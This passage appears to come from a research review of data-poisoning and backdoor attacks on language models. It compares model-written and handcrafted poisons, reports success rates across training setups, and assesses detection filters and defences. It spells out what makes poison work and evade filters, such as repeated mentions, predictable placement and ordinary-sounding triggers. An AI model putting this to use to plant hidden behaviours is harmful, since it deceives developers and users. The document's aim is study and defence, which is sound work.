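Mentioning the item five times per poem instead of once more than doubled the average success rate, from 26.0% to 57.7% with a fixed item and from 21.1% to 50.4% with any item of a kind. Five mentions give the model more tokens to learn from in each example. They also make success easier, because a new poem counted if it contained the item even once, and a model that has learned to repeat an item has several chances to include it. However, a brand name repeated five times in one answer is more conspicuous, which is a drawback for an attacker.

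Success also depended on the kind of item. With five mentions, poems that used any year succeeded 77.9% of the time, and poems that always used 1997 succeeded 64.5% of the time. The ten training poems contained seven different years, but the models went on to use 39 on average, so they had learned to put a year in a poem rather than repeat the ones they had seen. With male pop singers, the models mostly repeated the two or three names from the training poems, and success fell to 12.7%, compared with 50.4% when every poem named Michael Jackson.

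Sun and colleagues also found that items more common on the web tended to work better. But they tested only four fixed items, each of a different kind, so they could not separate the effect of how common an item is from the effect of its kind. Shu and colleagues saw the opposite with AutoPoison, where the invented brand had the largest effect, and Gibble was also invented.

Longer answers were harder to poison. With one mention of a fixed item, the success rate was 33.7% for texts of about 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. In a follow-up with Qwen-2-7B, the researchers controlled where the item appeared. These are the results for 1,000-word texts:

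| Position of the item in the poisoned text | 1997 | Guatemala |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| In the first fifth | 45.6% | 55.6% |
| In the last fifth | 32.2% | 43.8% |

The researchers conclude that long texts dilute the training signal. The table suggests, more specifically, that the model learns faster when it can predict where the item belongs, near the beginning or the end. Predictable placement may also have helped the Gibble attack, because its advertisements usually came at the end of a short answer.

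Success also depended on how much freedom the task allowed. The mean success rate was 38.8% for poems based on a title, 22.0% for stories expanded from a short summary and 12.3% for stories that had to include given facts. A poem can be set in Guatemala without contradicting the user's request, but an unrelated country is harder to fit into a story about specified events. In tests with places and names, doubling the number of poisoned examples raised success on the hardest task in seven of eight settings, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%.

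The sampling method made almost no difference. Success averaged 38.9% when three of the models chose tokens partly at random and 38.4% when they always took the most probable token. This is evidence against one possible explanation for some of the low rates for AutoPoison and for the Python attack of Yan and colleagues, namely that always taking the most probable token strongly suppresses a planted behaviour.

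### Does size matter here?

Across all three tasks, Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation between model size and attack success (0.05, after accounting for the other factors). The results for poems are more consistent with an effect of size. The two largest models had two of the three highest means, and within the Qwen-2 family the mean rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 37.1% at 7 billion and 52.2% at 14 billion, then dipped to 47.6% at 32 billion. Both of the largest models belong to that family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how Qwen-2 was built.

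*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which larger models seemed more susceptible to poisoning. Bowen and colleagues found a similar tendency, with exceptions.

### The effect of the training method

Nearly all of these PoisonForge results come from models trained with LoRA, which leaves each original matrix of weights *W* unchanged and adds a trained correction, *BA*:

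$$W' = W + BA$$

*B* is a tall, narrow matrix, and *A* is a short, wide one. The width of *B* is called the rank. If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, which both studies used, *A* and *B* together contain about 524,000, or 3% as many.

On three models, Sun and colleagues compared LoRA with training all the weights. In a separate comparison, they kept LoRA but counted the instruction's tokens in the loss as well as the response's. The figures are mean success rates for poems:

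| Model | LoRA | All weights | LoRA, loss on response | LoRA, loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.1% | 9.0% | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% | 2.9% | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 40.3% | 2.1% | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| Average | 43.1% | 4.7% | 38.6% | 17.7% |

The attack nearly failed at 4.7%, and some of those poems might have mentioned the item even without the poisoning. The tenfold lower learning rate for full training may explain part of the gap.

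Other experiments show that poison can survive full training. Chaudhari and colleagues fully trained the models behind all five behaviours in the earlier table, from phishing links to code, and the teachers' success rates ranged from 46.8% to 82.8%. Yan and colleagues' Biden attack also survived full training. Both groups used more training data than PoisonForge. The main Gibble experiments made ten passes through about 10,000 examples, roughly 16 times as much training as PoisonForge's six passes through 1,010. If the full-parameter runs followed the same schedule, the models had far more opportunity to learn the poison. The 4.7% result came from ten poisoned examples, a short run and a low learning rate, so it doesn't show that full training protects models in general.

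LoRA can even be the safer choice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, added a fixed string, the trigger, to some of a BERT classifier's training texts and changed their labels. Models trained with LoRA resisted this attack better than fully trained ones on most tasks, even though full training again used a tenth of LoRA's learning rate. They argue that a low-rank correction has less capacity to encode a separate rule for the trigger. Higher ranks made LoRA more vulnerable in their tests, and their default rank was 8, not 64. But the two studies also differ in the type of model and the kind of poison, among other things, so rank alone probably doesn't explain their opposite results.

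The PoisonForge result matters most to people who adapt an open model for a particular purpose. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes LoRA as the standard way to do this and notes that public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA corrections for download.

Sun and colleagues suggest counting the instruction in the loss as a defence, which is an easy change for a developer. They think it works because the model spends part of its training predicting instructions, which contain no poison. The change also gives less weight to the good responses, so a developer would need to check that the model still learns its ordinary tasks just as well. The benefit varied widely, from 7 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B to 33 for Qwen-2-7B.

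### Missing clean examples and missing controls

The Gibble teacher and the PoisonForge models were trained on no clean examples of the target task, which made the attacker's job easier. If the Gibble teacher's data had included 500 clean review summaries, the same number as for each of its other tasks, the local poisoning rate would have been 4.8% instead of 100%. The formula that fitted the Biden experiments would then predict advertisements in fewer than 5% of summaries, not 69.4%. In PoisonForge, including 50 clean poems, the usual number per task, would have lowered the local rate to 16.7%.

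The coding experiments may be an exception. Chaudhari and colleagues drew the training data for those experiments at random from 20,000 Python requests, which probably included some ordinary password generators. For most targets, though, an attacker poisoning a broad instruction dataset would need more than 10 or 25 examples, or a subject that the dataset hardly covers.

Neither study trained a model on the same number of human-written advertisements, or on clean responses with the brand name inserted by rule. Without such a control, the high success rates could be due as much to the absence of clean examples, the repeated passes and the easily recognised task as to the quality of the writing.

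## Are model-written poisons more potent than handcrafted ones?

Neither draft-and-revise study compared its attack with a handcrafted one. Two other studies did, and they got opposite results. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues found that AutoPoison planted its behaviours more often than handcrafted poison did. In the AutoBackdoor experiments of Li and colleagues, the strongest handcrafted trigger usually beat the model-written one. Shu and colleagues varied the response in the training example, while Li and colleagues mainly varied the trigger in the instruction.

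### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To isolate the effect of the writing, a researcher would keep the target behaviour, the instructions, the number of poisoned examples, the victim model and the training the same. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data.

How the model is trained can matter even more than the poisoned text. In the original AutoPoison experiments, fewer than 10% of answers named McDonald's. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) reused the same 5,200 McDonald's examples in an attack where the attacker trains the model and hides the behaviour until someone quantises it (stores its weights less precisely to save memory). Up to 74.7% of the quantised models' answers named McDonald's.

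Less obvious differences can also decide the result. Sun and colleagues roughly doubled their success rate by naming an item five times per example instead of once, so a fair comparison should match the number of mentions. The variety of triggers matters too. *GREAT* (2025), which attacks training from human feedback, compares its set of natural-language triggers with an equal number of randomly chosen phrases. For single-phrase triggers, it averages results over several models, each trained with a different phrase, so one lucky choice has less influence.

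### AutoPoison against an inserted phrase

For the brand-mention attack, Shu and colleagues met most of these conditions. For both methods, they used the same pool of 5,200 instructions, poisoned the same number of examples, and trained the same three OPT models for three passes with the same settings. They also repeated runs with three different random selections of poisoned examples.

The measure was the number of answers, out of about 15,000, that named McDonald's at least once. This count rose with the poisoning rate for both methods, but AutoPoison had the larger effect, and the handcrafted phrase did very little. Larger models were also more susceptible. A follow-up on the smallest model reports raw counts instead of percentages to make the gap between the handcrafted attack and a clean model visible.

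However, inserting "at McDonald's" at a random point is a weak form of handcrafted poison. Suppose an answer has 100 places where the phrase could go, and the attacker poisons 10% of the training examples. If nothing else indicates the place, a perfectly fitted model starts the phrase at the first place with probability

$$0.10 \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. The probability barely rises as the answer continues without the phrase, reaching only 0.11% at the last place. Shu and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so this model would never write the phrase. If they had instead drawn tokens according to their probabilities, the same model would have written it in 10% of answers.

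AutoPoison's brand mentions are easier to elicit because the oracle model puts them where they make some sense. After "many companies, including", a clean model may spread its probability over dozens of names, so McDonald's can become the most probable name with a fairly small share of the total. This would explain why the brand turned up in lists of companies. Sun and colleagues found that the sampling method made almost no difference to their attack, but a model had also chosen where to put the items in that attack.

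The oracle could also name the brand several times in a response, while the handcrafted method inserted it once. A stronger handcrafted attack would add a whole sentence recommending McDonald's at a predictable place in the answer. Shu and colleagues' results show that AutoPoison beats careless insertion, which is a much easier test than beating that stronger attack.

### AutoPoison against a stock apology

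The two poisons in the over-refusal comparison teach different behaviours. AutoPoison's refusals give reasons, unlike the handcrafted stock apology, and Shu and colleagues counted only refusals with reasons. Models trained on the apology produced fewer such refusals as the poisoning rate rose, probably because they had learned to use the apology instead.

The researchers also removed duplicates of the apology from the handcrafted models' answers before counting, so a model that repeated it 2,000 times would get no more credit than one that used it once. Removing duplicates makes sense if the goal is to keep users from noticing anything wrong, but an attacker who just wants an unhelpful model would be satisfied with the apology.

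Another measurement gives a rough idea of how often the apology appeared. Shu and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers related to the questions. The apology itself scored 0.04 on the training instructions, while a clean model's answers averaged about 0.68. If the apology caused the whole drop in a poisoned model's score, its share of the answers is

$$s = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{poisoned score}}{\text{clean score} - 0.04}$$

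With 10% of the training data poisoned, this gives:

| Model | Clean score | AutoPoison score | Stock apology score | Implied share of apologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 16% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 13% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 13% |

Rounding in the published scores could move these shares by one or two percentage points, and the apology may score differently on the test questions. Still, the estimates suggest that the apology appeared in more than a tenth of new answers. The same calculation doesn't work for AutoPoison, because its refusals discuss the question and so score almost as high as ordinary answers. The handcrafted attack may have produced as many refusals as AutoPoison, although its refusals were less convincing.

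### AutoBackdoor against handcrafted triggers

Li and colleagues compared AutoBackdoor with four attacks that use handcrafted triggers. Two are versions of BadNets, an early backdoor attack, and insert a rare word at a random place or at the start of the request. The third, VPI, uses a fixed phrase, and the fourth, MTBA, uses several triggers. All the attacks used the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the same victim models and the same training settings. The instructions differed because each attack had its own trigger.

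These are average success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B at recommending McDonald's and at calling it an AI company (the false-facts task).

| Trigger | Recommendation, 10 examples | 100 | 200 | False facts, 10 examples | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, random place | 42.1% | 83.8% | 94.6% | 32.0% | 82.0% | 92.7% |
| Rare word, at the start | 41.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% | 49.1% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
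| Fixed phrase | 47.3% | 88.8% | 94.6% | 46.0% | 82.3% | 90.1% |
| Several triggers | 42.5% | 85.7% | 94.0% | 34.7% | 81.1% | 88.5% |
| AutoBackdoor | 45.9% | 88.1% | 95.1% | 33.1% | 79.7% | 87.2% |

A rare word at the start was the strongest trigger with 100 or more examples. On Llama, with 100 recommendation examples, its success rate was 98.28%, compared with 88.95% for AutoBackdoor. On Qwen, with 200 false-fact examples, its rate was 90.20%, compared with 63.14% for AutoBackdoor. Li and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task, model and number of examples, including some with 50 examples. AutoBackdoor beat the rare word in five, tied in two and lost in 17.

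Li and colleagues summarise their results more favourably, describing agent-made backdoors as more effective than handcrafted ones and AutoBackdoor's success rates as competitive or superior. On Qwen with 100 false-fact examples, their published figures put AutoBackdoor at 43.73%, below the fixed phrase at 46.86% and the several triggers at 48.67%, although they write that it outperformed both. They correctly report that AutoBackdoor beat every handcrafted attack on Llama with ten recommendation examples, but the closest handcrafted attack reached 60.33% against its 60.67%, a difference of less than one answer in a test of 50.

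Each test used only about 50 prompts, so at a true success rate of 90%, chance alone could move a result by about eight percentage points either way. Some published rates are impossible in a single test of 50 prompts, so they may be averages of repeated runs, which would reduce the noise. Even then, many of the differences between attacks are too small to interpret, but the 27-point gap on Qwen is unlikely to be due to chance.

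The recommendation task may also have favoured AutoBackdoor. Its trigger was "fast food", and an unpoisoned Llama already named McDonald's in 33% of answers to requests containing that phrase. If the prompts for the other triggers made the brand a less obvious answer, those attacks started from a lower rate. On the false-facts task, which largely avoids this problem, AutoBackdoor had the lowest average of the five attacks with both 100 and 200 examples.

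An attack with a lower success rate can still be more useful to an attacker if ordinary users type its trigger. If a thousand requests mention fast food, a success rate of 88.95% means about 890 replies contain the planted answer. A rare trigger word that nobody types would produce no such replies, whatever its success rate.

### The objection that oracle models are trial and error

In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that asking an oracle model for poisoned text is slow trial and error and doesn't guarantee success. The oracle writes plausible text without checking how the victim model will react to it. They instead find a trigger word using the victim's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the model's loss.

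Their method starts with a candidate word at the end of each input and measures how much loss the model assigns to the attacker's chosen answer. To estimate the effect of replacing that word with another, it compares their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

Here *e* is an embedding and ∇ₑ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. A negative value means the new word should make the chosen answer more likely. The method lists the most promising replacements, runs the model on a random selection of them, keeps the best and repeats. For film reviews, it found the word "options". The attacker then adds the word to the end of the input in 40 of 4,000 training examples, leaving the instruction and label unchanged.

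Qiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a word that should make sentiment models answer "positive", and used its suggestion, "notably", for what they call the oracle baseline. They also tested the fixed string "cf". The next table shows accuracy with the trigger present, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "Reviews" is accuracy on negative film reviews, and "domains" is accuracy at sorting requests into 18 subject areas.

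| Model and task | Clean training | "cf" | ChatGPT's word | Learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, reviews | 96.5% | 3.1% | 56.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, domains | 91.8% | 38.6% | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, reviews | 96.1% | 17.3% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, domains | 93.0% | 41.2% | 16.6% | 17.4% |
| Flan-T5-3B, reviews | 94.5% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 8.0% |
| Flan-T5-3B, domains | 91.0% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 31.2% |
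| Flan-T5-11B, reviews | 96.1% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 7.5% |
| Flan-T5-11B, domains | 91.6% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 22.0% |

The learned word was the only trigger that worked well on every model. On Flan-T5, the other two had almost no effect. ChatGPT's word also failed on school maths problems, where the learned word worked much better. These results support the claim that gradients make an attack more reliable, although ChatGPT's word was slightly stronger than the learned one when both Llama models were sorting requests.

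We can learn little about AutoPoison from these results, however, even though Qiang and colleagues present the baseline as following its idea. In AutoPoison, the oracle writes whole responses and there is no trigger word. In this baseline, the oracle contributes a single word and the training answer is just a label such as "positive", so the attack makes no use of a language model's ability to write a natural answer.

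Later work weakens the objection further. Sun and colleagues attacked 12 open models with model-written examples, and the attack success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of them in their most vulnerable setting. They also built a model that predicts an attack's success from choices such as the type of item and the number of mentions, which would reduce an attacker's need to guess. They report that the patterns it uses carry over to new tasks.

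Model-written poison also requires less access to the victim model. Qiang and colleagues assume the attacker can query that model for losses and gradients, although a word learned on Llama-2-7B also worked on the 13-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4o-mini's weights, but they uploaded 100 AutoBackdoor examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and achieved a 97.96% success rate in the recommendation task. With ten examples, the rate was 47.05%, not far above the 26% to 36% they measured on an unpoisoned open model.

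None of this guarantees that an attack will work. The same approach can work well on one model and less well on another, as AutoBackdoor's 63.14% on Qwen shows. An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by training an open model on the poison first. An attacker can also combine the two approaches, as You et al. did when they had GPT-3.5 write poisoned texts and then used a classifier to select the most effective ones.

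### Which poison is harder to remove?

A planted behaviour is more useful to an attacker if it survives later attempts to clean the model. Li and colleagues applied four defences to Llama-3.1-8B after poisoning it with 200 examples:

- Clean training continues training on unpoisoned examples.
- Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little.
- CleanGen compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of another model and replaces suspicious tokens as it writes.
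- CROW trains the model to keep its internal activations consistent from one layer to the next.

The table gives the success rates that remained, with the range for the four handcrafted attacks:

| Defence | Recommendation, handcrafted | Recommendation, AutoBackdoor | False facts, handcrafted | False facts, AutoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7–98.7% | 96.3% | 98.2–100% | 98.3% |
| Clean training | 70.5–78.7% | 73.5% | 74.1–79.0% | 68.8% |
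| Pruning | 65.7–74.8% | 71.4% | 73.1–89.2% | 78.5% |
| CleanGen | 67.4–73.5% | 75.5% | 70.6–96.1% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 72.3–85.6% | 89.8% | 64.3–84.3% | 93.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that AutoBackdoor is harder to remove than handcrafted attacks, but this is clear only for CROW. Under clean training and pruning, AutoBackdoor falls within the range of the handcrafted attacks or below it. Against CleanGen, AutoBackdoor survived slightly better than any handcrafted attack in the recommendation task, but the attack that inserts a rare word at a random place survived best in the false-facts task.

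The researchers suggest that CROW fails because AutoBackdoor's triggers and responses resemble normal text and cause no abrupt change between the model's layers. This fits the recommendation results, where the fixed phrase had the second-highest rate after CROW was applied. But if natural wording is the reason, a trigger chosen by a person could have the same advantage. CROW barely worked against AutoBackdoor, and it noticeably lowered the quality of the model's general answers, from 7.18 to 6.42 out of 10.

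How well further training removes a poison may depend more on the choice of clean data than on who wrote the poison. Qiang and colleagues trained poisoned models further on clean examples from the same datasets they had used for the attack. For Llama-2-7B, this raised accuracy on negative reviews containing the trigger from 10.9% to 98.0%, though accuracy on positive ones fell from 100% to 86.1%. On the task of sorting requests, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 70.6%. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since training on clean reviews removed their peer-review attack, but training on general instructions left the attacks in the other two tasks largely intact.

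### Why a rare trigger can be learned faster

Clean examples almost never contain a rare word, and a simple model shows how this speeds up learning. Suppose a classifier decides whether to show the planted behaviour by adding up weighted features of the request, and all its weights start at zero. After one training step, its score for a new request *x* changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} x_i \cdot x \;-\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{clean}} x_j \cdot x$$

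The product of two requests is larger when they share more features. Each poisoned example that resembles the new request raises the score, and each clean example that resembles it lowers the score.

Suppose there are 100 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples, and the new request contains the trigger and has an average similarity of 0.5 to the poisoned ones. If the trigger is a rare word, the average similarity to the clean examples might be 0.02, for a total of 50 − 20 = 30. An everyday phrase shares more features with clean requests. If it doubles the similarity to the clean examples, the total falls to 50 − 40 = 10, so the planted behaviour still gains, but only a third as much. These numbers are illustrative, and a language model is far more complicated, but the same competition between poisoned and clean examples should occur in its training.

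The AutoBackdoor results suggest that a predictable trigger position also matters. With 100 examples, a rare word placed at random did about as well as AutoBackdoor, averaging 83.8% against AutoBackdoor's 88.1% for recommendations and 82.0% against 79.7% for false facts. Putting the rare word at the start raised both averages to about 96%, so much of the strongest handcrafted attack's advantage may come from always putting the trigger in the same place. Rarity alone wasn't enough in Qiang and colleagues' experiments either, since "cf" worked on both Llama models but not on Flan-T5.

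### What fluent responses may add

Fluency may help more in the response, especially when users ask open-ended questions unlike those in the training data. Each AutoPoison response connects the brand with a question in a different way. Shu and colleagues' victim models could then make new connections, such as presenting a YouTube link as a recipe or an album. Inserting a phrase at random gives the model no such examples, and the stock apology gives it only one sentence to copy.

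The apology probably spread to new questions, so handcrafted behaviour can generalise too. AutoPoison seems to add the ability to adapt the behaviour to each question. Shu and colleagues illustrate this with selected answers but did not measure whether it makes AutoPoison succeed on a wider range of questions than a well-designed handcrafted attack.

Fluent poison may also damage ordinary answers less. In every setting, GPT-4 graded AutoBackdoor's models slightly higher on general questions than any handcrafted model. With 200 recommendation examples, they scored 7.06 to 7.18 out of 10, while the best handcrafted model of each type scored 6.92 to 7.00. This agrees with the evidence that training on model-written text causes less forgetting, but differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points could easily come from the particular training run or the grader.

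### Human writing against model writing

All these handcrafted attacks use rules or templates, so they don't show how a language model compares with a skilled human writer. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained the same victim model on human-written and model-written versions of the same poisoned responses. Researchers also haven't usually recorded whether a person or a model wrote the poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* collected details of each attack such as the amount of poison, whether it was clean-label and whether it survived further training, but not who wrote it.

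The closest evidence comes from text classifiers. You et al. found that biblical-style rewrites by GPT-3.5 worked far better than rewrites by an older style-transfer model, so writing quality can matter when the style is the trigger. For chat models, Yan et al. compared virtual prompt injection with AutoPoison, but a language model wrote the responses for both, so the comparison doesn't test model-written poisons against handcrafted ones.

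A direct test would be fairly simple. Copywriters and a language model could each answer the same 500 instructions and recommend the same invented brand once, in the same part of each answer. A third set could use the original clean answers with a fixed sentence recommending the brand added at that point. Researchers would train several copies of one model on each set, along with the same clean data, and count how often each copy mentioned the brand in answers to new questions. Because the brand is invented, a model trained only on clean data would almost never mention it, and the repeated training runs would show how much of any difference between the sets was due to chance.

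## Are model-written poisons harder to detect?

Model-written poisons evade most of the simple checks that catch inserted phrases and repeated apologies, but not all checks. When Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT grade their training data for quality, only about 3 of 520 poisoned examples about OpenAI passed. But a GPT-4 judge missed more than nine in ten of AutoBackdoor's prompts. These results seem to conflict mainly because the two models graded different parts of an example for different faults. Some poisons that look harmless individually are easier to notice when a developer compares many examples.

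### Fluency scores

Shu and colleagues scored the same 5,200 training responses before and after each attack. Their coherence score measures how closely a response relates to its instruction. MAUVE compares two collections of text and equals 1 when they match.

| Responses | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Inserted phrase | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| AutoPoison brand mention | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
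| Stock apology | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| AutoPoison refusal | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

AutoPoison's brand mentions raised perplexity by about a quarter, much less than the inserted phrase did. Its refusals had lower perplexity than the clean responses, so a filter that discards the text with the highest perplexity would tend to remove clean examples first. The refusals' MAUVE score was still low, because a set of refusals doesn't resemble a set of answers, even if each one is well written.

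Inserting a phrase into the original answer scored better on coherence and MAUVE than AutoPoison, which replaces the whole answer. The paper describes the original answers as human responses, but GPT-4 wrote them, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote AutoPoison's replacements. Some of the difference may therefore come from the change of model rather than from the brand. Scoring GPT-3.5-turbo's ordinary answers to the same instructions could have separated the two effects.

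How much an inserted phrase raises perplexity also depends on the length of the answer, which the averages don't show. Suppose a three-token phrase adds 20 to a response's total loss, and the response otherwise has the clean average perplexity of 3.90. The phrase raises perplexity to about 7.8 in a 20-token answer, but only to about 4.6 in a 100-token answer, which is below AutoPoison's average. A filter that scored a few words at a time would probably catch the phrase in both answers. It might also flag the brand name in an AutoPoison response, but names are often surprising in clean text too.

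Chaudhari and colleagues measured the perplexity of their poisoned responses, which advertised the fictitious company Gibble. The poisoned responses averaged 7.8 and the clean ones 14.1, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would have kept the poison. However, they measured perplexity with Gemma2-27B, the model that had written the advertisements, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own writing. The clean responses also came from other tasks in a collection built from older datasets. A developer who scored the data with a different model, or compared the advertisements with clean review summaries, might see a smaller gap or none.

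### Grading examples for quality

The filter that worked well for Yan and colleagues came from AlpaGasus, a method for training a better model on fewer examples. ChatGPT rates each instruction-response pair, and the developer keeps only those that score above a threshold. The researchers expected this to catch virtual prompt injection because the attacker removes the virtual prompt, which leaves a response that doesn't quite fit its instruction.

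They report the size and poisoning rate of each filtered dataset, so we can estimate how many of the 520 poisoned examples remained. The table also shows how much the virtual prompt lowered the quality of the oracle model's answers to test questions, as graded by GPT-4 out of 10.

| Planted behaviour | Drop in oracle's quality score | Poisoned examples left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 1% |
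| Negative about Biden | 2.1 | 14 | 3% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 | 2% |
| Negative about abortion | 0.8 | 64 | 12% |
| Positive about abortion | 0.6 | 83 | 16% |
| Positive about Biden | 0.6 | 106 | 20% |
| Print statement in Python code | not graded | 6 | 1% |

The quality filter removed at least 80% of the poison in every setting, but it also removed about 82% of the clean data. Discarding examples at random at the same rate would have left about 93 poisoned examples. The filter left more than that for positive answers about Biden, so the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%. It did only slightly better than chance for positive answers about abortion. But in four of the seven settings, it was far more likely to remove a poisoned example than a clean one.

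The poison mostly survived where the slant did little damage to the answer. An unprompted list of criticisms makes an answer about Biden's health care plan worse, and a quality rating can reflect that. Clean answers about Biden were already mostly positive, so a little more praise changed them less.

After filtering, the planted behaviour fell to about the level of a clean model in the four settings with the fewest poisoned examples left. The Biden result shows that a high local poisoning rate isn't enough by itself. If the filter removed Alpaca's seven clean Biden examples at the same rate as other clean data, only one or two remained beside the 14 poisoned ones, so around 90% of the remaining Biden examples were poisoned. The attack still failed, probably because 14 examples were too few to teach the slant.

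### Judging the question alone

Li and colleagues instead had their GPT-4 judge read only the user's instruction and rate how well any trigger was hidden, from 1 (conspicuous) to 5 (no visible trace). They told it to look for odd words, awkward grammar and phrases that didn't suit the topic.

In the fast-food task, the judge detected nearly 100% of the prompts with a rare trigger word and 40% to 70% of those with a fixed phrase or several triggers, but only 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's. The paper's examples show why. One handcrafted prompt has the made-up word "BadMagic" in the middle of a question about fast food, and another has "Discussing OpenAI" before a question about where to eat late at night. The AutoBackdoor example is "What are some popular fast food options for a quick meal?"

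That question is ordinary, and a clean dataset could easily contain it. A judge that flagged it would also have to flag thousands of other ordinary questions. We would need the judge's flag rate on clean questions about the same subject to know whether 5% to 8% counts as detection at all. The low rate is also weak evidence that machine writing in particular is hard to detect, since a person who chose "fast food" as the trigger could have typed the same question.

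AutoBackdoor's agent reviews its prompts and revises any that sound unnatural, which is close to what the judge checked. That review may have removed a few awkward examples, but a common phrase in a sensible question needs little revision.

The faults in AutoBackdoor's data are in the responses. A judge that reads both the instruction and the response would probably catch a claim that McDonald's is a leading AI company, as would any fact-checker. The fast-food answers are harder to catch, because recommending McDonald's once is a reasonable reply to a question about fast food. A judge that sees one example at a time cannot detect that 199 others make the same recommendation.

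Yan and colleagues' filter would probably also have passed many of these recommendations, because it rated how well a response answered its instruction, and the planted content here does answer it.

### Asking a judge about bias

Chaudhari and colleagues also had a judge read the responses, but for bias instead of quality. Qwen2-32B rated each pair from 1 to 10. Its instructions covered many kinds of bias because a defender wouldn't know which one to expect. The advertisements received low scores, and the distribution of those scores looked the same as for clean examples from five other tasks. Those tasks included summarising newspaper editorials and identifying hateful phrases, where some clean examples may well mention biased material. The comparison didn't include clean product-review summaries, which would have better tested whether the advertisement itself affected the score.

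The attackers had also revised the advertisements to satisfy Qwen2-14B, a smaller model from the same family as the judge. This gave the poison an advantage, but probably not a decisive one, because even advertisements written in a single attempt received low bias scores. The wording of the question probably mattered more.

The researchers also tried three specialised detectors:

- A toxicity classifier gave both the clean and the poisoned responses a score of 0%.
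- HONEST, which despite its name looks for hurtful language, scored the poisoned responses 0.008 and the clean ones 0.006.
- Regard, which measures how positively a text portrays people or groups, rated 61.4% of the clean responses negative, compared with 32.9% of the poisoned ones.

None of these tools was built to find advertising. Chaudhari and colleagues treat the Regard result as further evidence of stealth, because the poisoned summaries look more neutral than the clean ones. But the difference is large, which makes sense because a cheerful advertisement softens a summary of a complaint. A developer couldn't use this difference to identify any single poisoned example, but could notice it by comparing the poisoned summaries as a group with clean summaries of the same reviews.

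The paper proposes giving judges specific rules for each task. A rule for review summaries could forbid suggestions of other products, and one for code could require libraries from an approved list. A person would check whatever the judges flagged. The first rule closely fits the Gibble advertisements, and the second would catch the unverified library in the paper's web-scraping attack. The paper doesn't test these rules, and a developer would have to write them for every task without knowing which one an attacker had chosen. Rules are also harder to write for open-ended requests, where mentioning a company is often helpful.

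### Would people notice?

These studies provide little direct evidence on whether people can spot the poison. Shu and colleagues assume that fluent, relevant responses would be hard to detect by hand, and Li and colleagues say the same of AutoBackdoor's triggers, but neither group reports asking people to search a dataset for them. BGMAttack's "human cognition" assessments were automatic. Yan and colleagues read their poisoned models' answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

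A person who reads a small sample of a dataset will often encounter poison but may not recognise it. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, 300 randomly chosen examples have a 95% chance of including at least one that is poisoned. At a rate of 0.05%, the lowest that Yan and colleagues tested, the chance is 14%. Even then, the reader would see only a critical but plausible answer about a politician.

### Why detectors of machine-written text don't help

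A detector of machine-written text could help find poisoned examples if people had written the clean data. But in the virtual prompt injection experiments, the same model wrote both the clean and the poisoned responses, so even a perfect detector would have flagged the whole dataset.

AutoPoison's clean and poisoned responses came from two different OpenAI models, so a tool that recognised each model's style might have separated them. But developers often combine responses from several models, and an attacker can use one of the same models. A difference in style would then show only that the data came from more than one source, which the developer probably already knew.

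Even when humans wrote the clean data, false alarms are a serious problem if poison is rare. With GPTZero's error rates in the BGMAttack tests, a detector would flag about 130 of the 520 poisoned examples in a dataset of 52,000, along with about 4,100 clean ones. Only about 3% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. If models had written the clean data too, the detector would flag clean and poisoned examples equally often, and 1% of the flagged examples would be poisoned, the same as in the whole dataset.

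### What repetition can reveal

A language model can word each poisoned example differently, but the examples still have to teach the same behaviour. That often requires some kind of repetition, which a developer can look for across the dataset.

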